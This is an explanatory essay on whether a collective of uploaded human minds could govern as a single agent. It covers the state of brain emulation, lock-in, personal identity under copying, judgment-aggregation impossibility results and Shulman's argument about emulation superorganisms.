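# Could a collective of uploaded minds govern as a single agent? Coherence, exit, lock-in and democratic accountability

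## Uploaded minds, group agents and lock-in

An uploaded mind, or upload, would be a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's thought and behaviour. The proposed technology for making one is called mind uploading or whole brain emulation. Nobody has built an upload, but philosophers, economists and futures researchers have written about them for decades. They have often discussed whether the person would survive the procedure, and sometimes what a society of uploads would be like. One question about such a society is whether a group of uploads could act as a single agent, with one set of aims and one policy. Another is what would happen to the group's members, and to everyone living under it, if it ruled.

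Human governments end for reasons that might not apply to uploads. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) groups these reasons under four headings: foreigners intervene, rulers age and die, new technologies favour new values, and people inside the state rebel. Foreign armies, for example, ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after twelve years. A group of uploads would avoid some of these threats. Its leaders would not age, a stored snapshot could replace a leader who was killed, and the group could staff its police with copies of people whose loyalty it had already checked.

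Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite two sources on how much immortality alone would change. The economist Bryan Caplan judged that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg's analysis found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Sandberg's figure suggests that most dictators lose power because other people remove them. If so, being able to replace the guards, clerks and generals matters more than being able to keep the leader alive.

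### Five things an operator could do with an upload

Copying is the simplest operation. An uploaded lawyer with hearings in two cities on the same morning could send a copy to each. The copies would start out identical but have different memories by lunchtime. A lineage is all the copies descended from one original upload. Saving means storing a snapshot, or saved state, from which new copies can start. If a surgeon saved her upload on the day she retired, a copy could start work forty years later with the skills she had that day.

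Resetting means replacing a running copy with one from an earlier saved state. Suppose an uploaded negotiator spends a month with the other side and comes to think they have a point. If her employer then resets her to the morning before the talks, she loses both her memory of that month and her change of mind.

An operator could also run an upload faster or slower than a brain runs. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) states that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. A minister running at a hundred times human speed would therefore experience a hundred days if she had one day to study a bill. Linking, finally, means giving two uploads a direct channel between their minds, so that one can remember a meeting that only the other attended. A link can be slight, but a deep enough link may turn the two into one mind, which is called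 merging.

### How far brain emulation has got

Specialists distinguish emulation from simulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Uploads have to be emulations to be useful in government, because the point of consulting a stored person is to get that person's judgement on something new.

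The usual starting point is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. By late 2026 researchers had complete connectomes only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly. The map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in September 2026. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date and reports that it covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Maps of larger brains are much less complete. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, several teams had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the reconstructions. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse was a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A human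 sample of about the same size contained some 16,000 identified cells, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of them.

As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a map of the connections between neurons gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron behaves electrically. Recordings of living brains could fill in some of this. But no team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect such coverage of a mammal's brain to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

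In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The fly consisted of a simulated body joined to a model of about 140,000 neurons, based on a map of a fly's brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the walking came from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, and that the team had chosen by hand the few neurons that steer those controllers. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

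In November, Muñoz Arias (2026) reported a stricter test in *The cyborg fly*. He ran the complete nervous systems of a female and a male fly, about 160,000 neurons each, in simulated bodies, and compared them with control networks whose connections he had shuffled. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis in every run. This response vanished when he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system but survived when he shuffled them only among cells of the same type, so it depended on which types of cell connect to which. A reflex that stiffens a leg against a push also appeared, and it survived in 39 of 40 settings when he replaced the muscles with various simulated motors and artificial muscles.

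However, neither fly could stand up, and coordinated six-legged walking and stable flight did not emerge. Walking and flight each needed an engineered controller, which the nervous system could command but not replace. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's fly, which had seemed to navigate by smell, and found that a hand-written rule steered it, while the network supplied a single number.

These are real results, but they concern reflexes and command signals rather than the capacities a citizen or an official needs, such as memory, learning and a settled character. Neither fly model meets Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which requires connections that grow and disappear with experience, interacting systems of brain chemicals, and neurons with more internal structure than these models have. Engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain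 on large computing clusters, but these used much simplified neurons and were tests of feasibility. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more hopeful. It projects a full map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and a running human emulation plausibly within a few decades. The mouse estimate depends on particular new methods of imaging and tracing. The human estimate is an extrapolation that assumes a brain map can be turned into a working emulation, which nobody has achieved even for the fly.

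### Whether copying the wiring would copy the mind

Emulation attracts people partly because it seems that an engineer could copy a mind without understanding it, just by getting the parts and their connections right. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts this in *Everything and More* (2022), because a connectome leaves out the brain's chemistry, which also matters to psychology. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change what neurons do without changing which neurons connect to which. This is how a drug can make a person sleepy, excited or tranquil.

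Mandelbaum thinks this leaves defenders of emulation with two uncomfortable options. If the mind depends on what the chemicals do, an emulator has to copy much finer detail, possibly down to single molecules, and can no longer take the shortcut. If consciousness depends on the biological material itself, as the philosopher Ned Block has argued, no program would have experiences, however detailed it was. Mandelbaum does not say that Block is right, only that his view is still a serious possibility.

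He then draws an awkward consequence from Block's view. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might have no desires. On many theories of belief, it would then have no beliefs either, because a state counts as a belief partly by combining with desires to produce action. The uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

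The argument from chemistry is strong against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough. It is weaker against Zanichelli and colleagues, who already say an emulation needs the chemical data, although Mandelbaum is surely right that the extra data would delay uploading. The argument from missing feelings to missing beliefs seems to matter less for politics than for ethics. Because an upload by definition reproduces its original's behaviour, it would bargain, vote and keep its promises as the original did, and so would be a political force whether or not it felt anything. Whether resetting or deleting an upload wrongs anyone does depend on consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that a person could survive as one much as a patient survives a coma.

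### When a group is an agent

Suppose uploads exist and some of them organise. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that any agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to process both and to act when the world does not match the specification. A small robot that looks for fallen cylinders and sets them upright meets these conditions.

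An organised group can also meet the conditions for agency. A central bank's committee forecasts inflation, has a target for it, and changes interest rates when the two differ. The crowd leaving a football ground has no forecast or target and no way of acting on either, although each person in it has beliefs and plans.

An agent must meet the conditions most of the time and across changing issues. Its beliefs must respond to the evidence and fit with one another, and its actions must make sense given its beliefs and aims. No one can deal with a council that resolves in March that it has no money, resolves in April to build a bridge, and sees no reason to revise either decision. A group agent in this sense is therefore a group with its own beliefs and goals, which are coherent enough to act on but need not match the members' one by one.

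None of this requires shared experience. Unity of reasoning means that one coherent set of beliefs and aims governs what the group does. Unity of experience means that a single subject has all the experiences, such as feeling a toothache and hearing the radio at the same time. The central bank has a fair degree of unity of reasoning, although nobody supposes that it feels pain. A man who cannot decide whether to leave his wife has unity of experience but, for the moment, poor unity of reasoning.

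Ordinary human groups have unity of reasoning at most, while closely linked uploads might also have unity of experience. The difference matters because a collective's ability to keep a treaty depends on its reasoning, while whether shutting it down ends one life or a thousand depends on experience. Shulman's superorganism, a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, would not need any common experience.

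### Singletons, lock-in and accountability

A group agent can be as weak as a chess club. At the opposite extreme is what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which one decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. Bostrom meant the term to be neutral, so either a democratic world government or a dictatorship could be a singleton.

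Unlike the idea of a singleton, which concerns power, lock-in concerns time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that an important feature of the long-term future locks in at a given moment if a very well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about it before that moment, but would afterwards give real probability to a much smaller set of outcomes. This imagined observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition, and so is a moment after which every powerful actor holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely ever to adopt others.

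In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in by what people are able to do. Lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This definition doesn't settle whether a constitution is locked in when officials could change it but never will, because someone selected or designed them not to want to. The answer depends on whose abilities count, so Finnveden and his co-authors prefer to define lock-in by probability. Their definition is more useful for a government that can choose which version of an official to run. But they admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the steadiness of people who have thought hard, remain open to argument and are unlikely to change their minds.

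Ordinary people, not only tyrants, might want lock-in for the sake of security. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but happened on the faster timescale of digital minds, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them in one normal lifespan. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace. An institution could also be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this might well be good.

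Whether votes remain a source of change depends on accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition is widely used, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In democratic accountability, the governed are the forum, directly or through people they elect. They can find out what their rulers do, demand reasons, impose consequences and remove them. An election in which voters don't know what their rulers have done gives them only the power of removal, and they can't use it well. Accountability is also separate from permanence. A military junta may answer to nobody and still fall within a year, while a constitution that guaranteed free elections for ever would lock in accountability itself.

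### Who survives when a mind can branch

Consequences for an official, including removal by vote, have to fall on someone in particular. Once officials can have copies, it is no longer obvious who that is.

Much of the writing on uploading starts from the view, which goes back to John Locke, that a person persists through time by psychological continuity. Derek Parfit gave this view an influential modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two stages of a life are psychologically connected when they are directly linked, as when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps a belief. Connectedness comes in degrees and fades over the years, so a woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being eight. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections from one day to the next, which can still link her to her eight-year-old self. An upload with its original's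 memories, plans and temperament would be psychologically continuous with the original in this sense. Parfit did not think it mattered if a machine, rather than a living brain, produced the last connection in the chain.

Branching is a problem for this view. Suppose that scanning destroys Ada's brain, and an operator starts two copies of her, one in Lagos and one in Lima. Each is continuous with Ada. If both are Ada, then they are identical to each other, because two things identical to a third are identical to one another. But they are clearly two people, since one can die while the other lives. Saying that only the Lagos copy is Ada would be arbitrary. The remaining option is that neither copy is Ada, but this seems strange too, because she would have survived if the operator had started only one copy, and it is hard to see how starting a second could kill her.

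Parfit accepted that Ada is neither copy but denied that this is bad news. On his view, her relation to each copy contains everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Continuity is what matters, and "identity" is just our word for continuity that does not branch. David Lewis kept the link between identity and what matters by arguing that two persons had shared Ada's body even before the split. Mark Johnston replied that a rare puzzle case is a poor reason to stop caring about identity in ordinary life, where nobody branches. His reply is good for human beings as they are, but less good for uploads, among whom branching might happen every working day.

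Parfit's view also explains why a reset is hard to judge. The negotiator's lineage continues from her saved state, so her employer can call the reset a month's amnesia, but nobody continues the copy who lived through that month and changed her mind. If the reset erased thirty years, "amnesia" would seem to understate the loss.

Courts and electorates would have to settle these matters before the metaphysics is resolved. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the law already holds people responsible for what they did much earlier in life. They suggest that related copies of a digital mind could perhaps share rights and responsibilities as a group, since the copies may resemble one another more closely than a person resembles their much younger self.

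Philosophers disagree about whether uploading preserves a person, even when it involves no branching. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers approached. Of those who answered a question about a teletransporter that recreates a traveller out of new matter, 35.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, 40.1 per cent chose death, and 24.8 per cent gave some other answer. When the question was about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, only 27.5 per cent chose survival, while 54.2 per cent chose death and 18.4 per cent gave other answers. About a thousand people answered the uploading question, many of them volunteers for extra questions, so small differences mean little, but the fourteen-point gap between the two figures for death is not small.

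One likely reason for the gap is that the teletransporter produces a living brain and uploading does not. In the same survey, the psychological view of personal identity was the most popular, at 43.7 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the biological view. Some philosophers seem to accept that psychological continuity preserves a person's identity but doubt, as Mandelbaum does, that software would provide it. This matters for consent, because anyone who uploads to join a collective is relying on the view that people survive uploading, which most of the philosophers who answered reject. If those philosophers are right, the founders of an uploaded government died when they uploaded, and other minds with their memories hold office.

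## Three minds voting on linked questions

Even if uploading does preserve people, a group of uploads still needs one coherent set of views before it can govern as a single agent. The obvious way to get one is to vote. Suppose three different uploads, A, B and C, form a council that has to decide whether defence spending should rise (r). All three accept that it should rise if and only if a neighbouring country is rearming (p) and higher spending would deter it (q). They vote like this:

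| | Neighbour is rearming (p) | Spending would deter it (q) | Spending should rise (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent. B thinks the neighbour is rearming but that no amount of spending will deter it, and C thinks spending would work but that there is nothing to deter. The council, however, votes that both conditions for higher spending are met and then votes against higher spending.

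The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described this problem in courts with several judges, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that it can arise in any group that decides on the basis of reasons. He calls it the discursive dilemma, because the group has to choose between following the majority on every question and holding consistent views.

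### The impossibility theorem

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no voting rule can satisfy three modest-looking conditions and always give the group rational views. Universal domain means that the rule works for any combination of individually rational views the members might hold. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who holds which views, so if A and B swapped opinions, the result would stay the same. Systematicity means that the rule treats all propositions alike. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

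For both members and the group, rational views are complete (for each proposition, they include it or its negation), consistent (they never include both) and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them). The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that has to judge p, q and "p and q".

The council shows why the theorem holds. Everyone accepts the rule about spending, so r can stand in for "p and q". Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept not-r. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every question. The council must therefore accept p, q and not-r or refuse all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because p and q imply r. If it refuses all three, completeness forces it to accept r, which implies p, even though it has refused p.

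The argument extends to any larger odd number of members, because we can add them in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting p, q and r and the other rejecting all three. Each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each proposition, so the majorities don't change. With an even number, the members can split equally over r, and the council must then accept both r and not-r or neither. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails as well.

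Systematicity is the most doubtful condition, and List and Pettit call it demanding. Suppose the council affirmed p, q or r only when all three members did, and otherwise affirmed the opposite. It would never contradict itself, because if all three members accept both p and q, they also accept r. But it would be biased towards "no". In the case above, it would declare that the neighbour was not rearming, although two of its three members think it is.

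This trick also fails when the questions have more logical links. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) restates the theorem that specialists now regard as canonical. The theorem drops the requirement that the group treat all questions alike. It requires only that the group settle each question by the votes on that question and follow its members when they are unanimous. If the links are dense enough, the only rule that meets these conditions and is always consistent is to let one member dictate every answer.

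### What each way out costs

The council could vote only on the premises, p and q, and derive r from them. Spending would then rise although two of the three members oppose it. Pettit describes a more extreme case, in which three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one. The company gives up the pay rise although all three owners oppose giving it up.

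Deciding premises first also requires agreement on which questions are the premises. C might be surer that spending should stay the same than she is of any claim about deterrence. She would then want the vote on r to correct the vote on q, and logic does not determine which of the two should be revised.

If the council voted only on r, spending would not rise and two of the three members would be satisfied, but the council would have no reasons for its decision. B voted no believing that deterrence would fail, and C believing that there was nothing to deter, and each thinks the other's reason is false. Citizens who asked the council to justify itself could get incompatible explanations from B and C but none from the council as a whole.

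Voting on the conclusion can also be much less accurate than voting on the premises. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) builds on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz to compare the two methods. Suppose both premises, p and q, are true, each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each, and all these judgments are independent. Each member then has only a 36 per cent chance of accepting both. A large council would almost certainly get the right answer by voting on the premises and the wrong one by voting on the conclusion. When at least one premise is false, voting on the conclusion does at least as well, but sometimes only because members' mistakes cancel out.

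Real governments rarely settle linked questions on the same day, so they usually let earlier decisions bind later ones. Pettit gives the example of a party that rules out tax rises in March, promises more for defence in June, and has to decide in September whether to spend more on everything else. A fresh vote in September might contradict the earlier promises. The party could drop an old promise each time this happened, but people would soon stop taking it seriously.

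If earlier decisions bind later ones, whoever sets the order of the questions chooses which member wins. If the council decides p and q first, it has to accept r. If it decides r and p first, it has to deny q, and if it decides r and q first, it has to deny p. The majority always loses on the last question, and the result matches one member's views exactly: A's if r comes last, B's if q does and C's if p does. With uploads, an operator who had saved states of all three members could rehearse the debate in every order before choosing one for the real meeting.

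Delegation makes this more explicit. The council could let A decide everything, which guarantees consistency but gives up anonymity. It could also let A decide only when the votes conflict, and give the others a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, whom shareholders can overrule. Here it would have the same result as voting on the premises.

The council could also require a supermajority before it takes a view. List and Pettit report that if a group votes on k propositions and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, it never contradicts itself. With three propositions, each needs more than two thirds of the votes. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member, and her views are consistent, so the accepted propositions are too. But in a council of three, more than two thirds means everyone, so this council would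 have no view on p, q or r. That is a problem for a government, which has to set a budget even when its members disagree.

Voting on the premises seems best for a council that has to answer to outsiders, because it gives them reasons they can challenge. The council would need some protection against whoever frames the premises, and its members would have to accept that it will sometimes do what most of them oppose.

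### How often the contradiction arises

Each member can hold one of four combinations of views on p and q, so a council of three has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles of opinion. The contradiction arises only when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. A, B and C can hold these views in six different arrangements. If all 64 profiles are equally likely, the chance of a contradiction is 6 in 64, or 9.4 per cent.

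The chance of a contradiction rises towards 25 per cent as the council grows. Each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of the members accept both premises, so in a large council r almost always loses, and the council contradicts itself nearly every time both premises win.

These figures depend heavily on the even spread of opinion. List calculates what happens when members lean slightly one way:

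| Members | Opinion evenly spread | 30% accept both premises, 25% only p, 25% only q, 20% neither | 55% accept both premises, 20% only p, 20% only q, 5% neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 11 | 22% | 32% | 30% |
| 31 | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| 101 | 25% | 71% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 25% | over 99% | under 1% |

As a group grows, the chance of a contradiction approaches certainty if each premise has majority support but the combination does not. It approaches zero if the combination has majority support too. More premises make a contradiction more likely. With ten true premises and independent judgments, members of a large council would have to be right about each premise more than 93 per cent of the time to make a contradiction unlikely.

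List admits that his evidence from real votes is anecdotal, but it is suggestive. In California in 1990, voters accepted two related environmental measures and rejected a third. In a sample of the electorate, fewer than 6 per cent had voted for that combination.

Uploads could avoid this problem by being alike. Three identical copies of A would vote the same way on everything, and the council would have A's views. But suppose the copies then spend a year in different jobs. One studies old arms races and stops believing that spending deters anyone. Another inspects the neighbour's factories and concludes that the neighbour is not rearming. The third still believes both premises. The council now has the same pattern of votes as in the original case, although no copy has changed her mind about more than one premise.

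If each copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving up each premise, the chance of a contradiction is about 4 per cent. It peaks at about 13 per cent when the chance of giving up each premise is one in three, so partly diverged copies can be more at risk than three strangers with evenly spread opinions. In a large council of copies, contradiction is very unlikely if the chance of giving up each premise is below about 29 per cent, and almost certain if it is between 29 and 50 per cent.

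This calculation assumes that the copies change their minds independently. *The Semirandom Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* uses a more general model, in which members' underlying judgments may be correlated in any way and only the errors added to them are independent. This model reasonably describes copies that start alike and then drift. Under mild conditions, the likelihood of a contradiction is zero, shrinks exponentially with the size of the group, shrinks only as the inverse square root of its size, or does not shrink. Adding more copies therefore does not reliably prevent contradictions.

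Members who disagree can still reach consistent conclusions by majority vote if their disagreement follows a certain pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, supposes that the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is then on the winning side of every vote, so the group adopts her views, which are consistent.

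A, B and C cannot form such a line. C is alone on p, B is alone on q and A is alone on r, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. But if C also came to doubt deterrence, they could line up as A, B, C, and the council would adopt B's views: the neighbour is rearming, spending would not deter it, and spending should not rise. List also proves that, for groups that can line up, majority voting is the only rule that is anonymous and systematic and gives rational results. The members can disagree on every question, as long as they differ along one dimension, such as from hawk to dove. Uploads from one lineage might well differ in this way for a while, but copies who had learned different things in different jobs might not.

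### Combining what the members want

Voting can make a group's goals incoherent too. Suppose the council's three members, A, B and C, have to choose between arming, negotiating and waiting. A prefers them in that order. B prefers negotiating, then waiting, then arming, and C prefers waiting, then arming, then negotiating. A and C prefer arming to negotiating, A and B prefer negotiating to waiting, and B and C prefer waiting to arming, so whatever the council chooses, a majority prefers something else. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. A shrewd neighbour could exploit the cycle by demanding a small concession for each change of policy. After three changes, the council would be back to its original policy and would have made three concessions.

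For a three-member council, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, so the chance of one is 5.6 per cent if all rankings are equally likely. Large groups are less at risk from cycles than from contradictory judgments. List shows that the probability of a cycle approaches zero as a group grows if each member is even slightly more likely to rank the best option first than any other. But if p and q are both true and members are only slightly better than chance at judging each, contradictions become almost certain.

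Rankings leave out how much each member cares. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group can have coherent goals if it takes strength of preference into account, but only goals of one form. Suppose each member maximises expected utility, which means that she values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the group does the same, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

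U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + c

If the group also sides with any member whose preference nobody else opposes, the weights can all be positive. The theorem holds because expected utility values a coin toss between two outcomes exactly halfway between them, both for each member and for the group. The group's valuation can depend only on the members' valuations, since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Adding the members' valuations with fixed weights is the only way to combine them that preserves these halfway values.

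For example, suppose A's utilities for arming, negotiating and waiting are 1, 0.8 and 0; B's are 0, 1 and 0.3; and C's are 0.5, 0 and 1. These numbers fit the rankings that produced the cycle. With equal weights the totals are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, so the council negotiates. Doubling C's weight changes the totals to 2, 1.8 and 2.3, so the council waits.

Somebody therefore has to choose the weights, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine who should do so or how. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would not change what she prefers, so her preferences alone cannot show how much a unit of her utility should count against a unit of B's. The example gives everyone's best option a value of 1 and worst a value of 0, which overweights a member who hardly cares. Founders could write the weights into a charter, or members could bargain over them, though each would then have a reason to exaggerate.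 The council would also have to decide whether a member who copies herself counts twice, as it would with votes.

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose the council's only members are A, who wants the neighbour to open its border, and B, who wants it closed. They are considering a public threat, which A is 90 per cent sure would open the border and B is 90 per cent sure would close it. Each would gain 1 from the result they want and lose 2 from the other. Each therefore expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and both vote for the threat. But whether the border opens or closes, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2. A council that adds their utilities with equal weights therefore expects a loss of 1 whatever probabilities it uses, and will reject a policy that both members support.

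Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this difficulty is general. They considered groups that combine their members' probabilities and utilities separately and then maximise expected utility. Only a dictatorial method can guarantee that such a group never chooses one option when every member prefers another. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that the problem remains even if the group doesn't combine probabilities and utilities separately. When members differ enough in both, respecting their unanimous preferences leads either to dictatorship or to no coherent group preference.

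Mongin later called agreements like the one between A and B "spurious unanimity". At least one of the two must be badly wrong about the border, which is a reason to ignore their agreement. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a group can average its members' beliefs and add up their utilities if it has to follow unanimous preferences only where members agree on the relevant probabilities. But the group will then sometimes overrule all its members at once, which is hard to describe as governing on their behalf.

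### Whether a consistent group has a mind of its own

A council that repairs its contradictions may hold views that no member holds. Pettit argues that any group with a purpose will end up in this position. It has to make judgments in order to act, and sooner or later its past judgments will determine the answer to a new question. If the group ignored them, it could not pursue its purpose effectively, and neither its members nor outsiders would rely on it. It therefore has to keep its judgments consistent, even against its members' votes. The worker-owners' company intends to give up the pay rise, though no owner does. Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent distinct from its members, with a mind of its own, and he and List defend a similar view in *Group Agency*.

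Pettit calls these groups persons because they can give their word and accept criticism for breaking it. We can criticise a party for promising lower taxes and higher spending on everything, but it makes less sense to criticise the public when polls show majorities for both, since each individual's views may be consistent. Pettit sees nothing mysterious in this, because two groups whose members had the same attitudes and followed the same procedures would make the same judgments. He describes group persons as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic", and does not think they perceive, remember or feel anything.

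Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the impossibility theorems. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing how her brain produced the intention, but a group's spokesman can learn what the group intends only by applying a rule, such as majority, to the members' votes. So if we can identify a group's intention at all, some rule must connect it to the members' attitudes. The theorems show that no such rule short of dictatorship always gives rational results. Flanagan concludes that group agency is not fully rational, rather than that groups have minds beyond their members' attitudes.

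He supports this by pointing to how people talk about courts. In the Tidewater case of 1949, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let citizens of the District of Columbia sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three justices relied on one ground and two on another, and a majority rejected each ground. Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Yet everyone treated the result as the Court's decision.

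List and Pettit could reply that a group can reflect on its contradictions. In *Group Agency* they describe a procedure in which members who notice an inconsistency vote on which judgment to revise. Flanagan answers that this is another rule, which real courts do not use, and that a vote among three or more revisions could itself produce a cycle. The defence council's vote would probably stall, since A would want to revise the judgment on r, B the one on q and C the one on p.

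Flanagan's argument is persuasive about courts but weaker against the idea that the council could be an agent. An agent need not always be coherent, and a council that votes on premises and keeps to the results would be coherent enough for other states to make treaties with. His argument also depends on the group being unable to speak for itself, which is true of three separate uploads who vote but might not be true of uploads who had merged closely enough to give a single first-person report.

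Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that the dilemma supports the existence of group minds only with a further argument that they are indispensable. One such argument is that the best explanations of social life require group minds, but rival explanations mention only individuals. Another is that people who share a purpose must enforce consistency on their group to achieve it. Roth thinks this second argument suits Pettit's examples better, but that Pettit then has to explain why it is rational for each individual to take part.

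In the council, such an account would have to explain why B and C should carry out a spending increase they both voted against. They might do so because they value the council's reliability more than they dislike this one budget, but a long run of such budgets could change that. Pettit himself holds that each member always decides whether to act in the group's name. If so, the council can keep to a consistent policy only as long as B and C are willing to help.

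## Many copies of one person

A council of strangers can keep to a consistent policy only while its outvoted members are willing to carry it out. Copies of one person might be far more willing to do so, especially if that person would give her life for a cause. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that such copies would form superorganisms, whose members are ready to die for the group's aims, and that competition would make these members the majority of all uploads. Shulman describes the seven-page paper as a very brief sketch, but its steps are clear enough to examine one at a time.

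### What deletion is worth

People produce much less when they are tired, distracted or bored, and nothing when they are asleep. An operator who saved an uploaded translator's state every few minutes could find when she worked best, perhaps on a morning after a good night's sleep. Whenever a page needed translating, the operator would start a copy from that state, let her finish the page, delete her, and give the hardware to the next copy. If the job needed background knowledge, one copy would first read the file, and the operator would save her state and start the short-lived copies from it. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of uploads.

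Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of uploads, gives a similar figure. Hanson estimates that spurs, his term for copies made for a short task, would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of the saving would probably come from never running anyone who is off duty. A worker on duty for eight to twelve hours a day needs hardware for all twenty-four, so running her only while she works cuts the hardware needed by a factor of two to three. Running her only when she is fresh would add much less to the saving. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) at Slate Star Codex Abridged quotes Hanson's figure that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, so a copy who started fresh would be only about 6 per cent below her best after an hour.

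This saving happens once, while Shulman's other source of productivity can compound. An operator could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, start the next generation from the best and delete the others. Productivity would double in 35 rounds if each round raised it by 2 per cent. The operator could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them better workers. Some of the successful methods would exploit quirks of one brain, so rival lineages could not catch up by borrowing them.

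Uploads who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape all this, whereas members of a superorganism would go along with it. But if uploads are conscious, many of the copies in the trials would be mentally ill throughout their short lives, which is much harder to accept than deletion.

### Testing copies and resetting them

An operator could use copies to find out whom to trust. Suppose it stages a test in which a smuggler offers a copy of a guard a bribe, and she believes the offer is real. If she refuses, the operator deletes her and starts another copy from the same saved state to do the real job. The new copy has the same disposition but no memory of the test. Employers can't do this with ordinary people, who remember the tests they take.

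Shulman also proposes long psychological examinations and direct observation of the running software. Direct observation would require someone to recognise loyalty in a working model of a brain. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when uploads arrive, so people will be able to run uploads and read their surface thoughts but hardly redesign them. If he is right, an operator would have to judge loyalty mostly by how copies behave.

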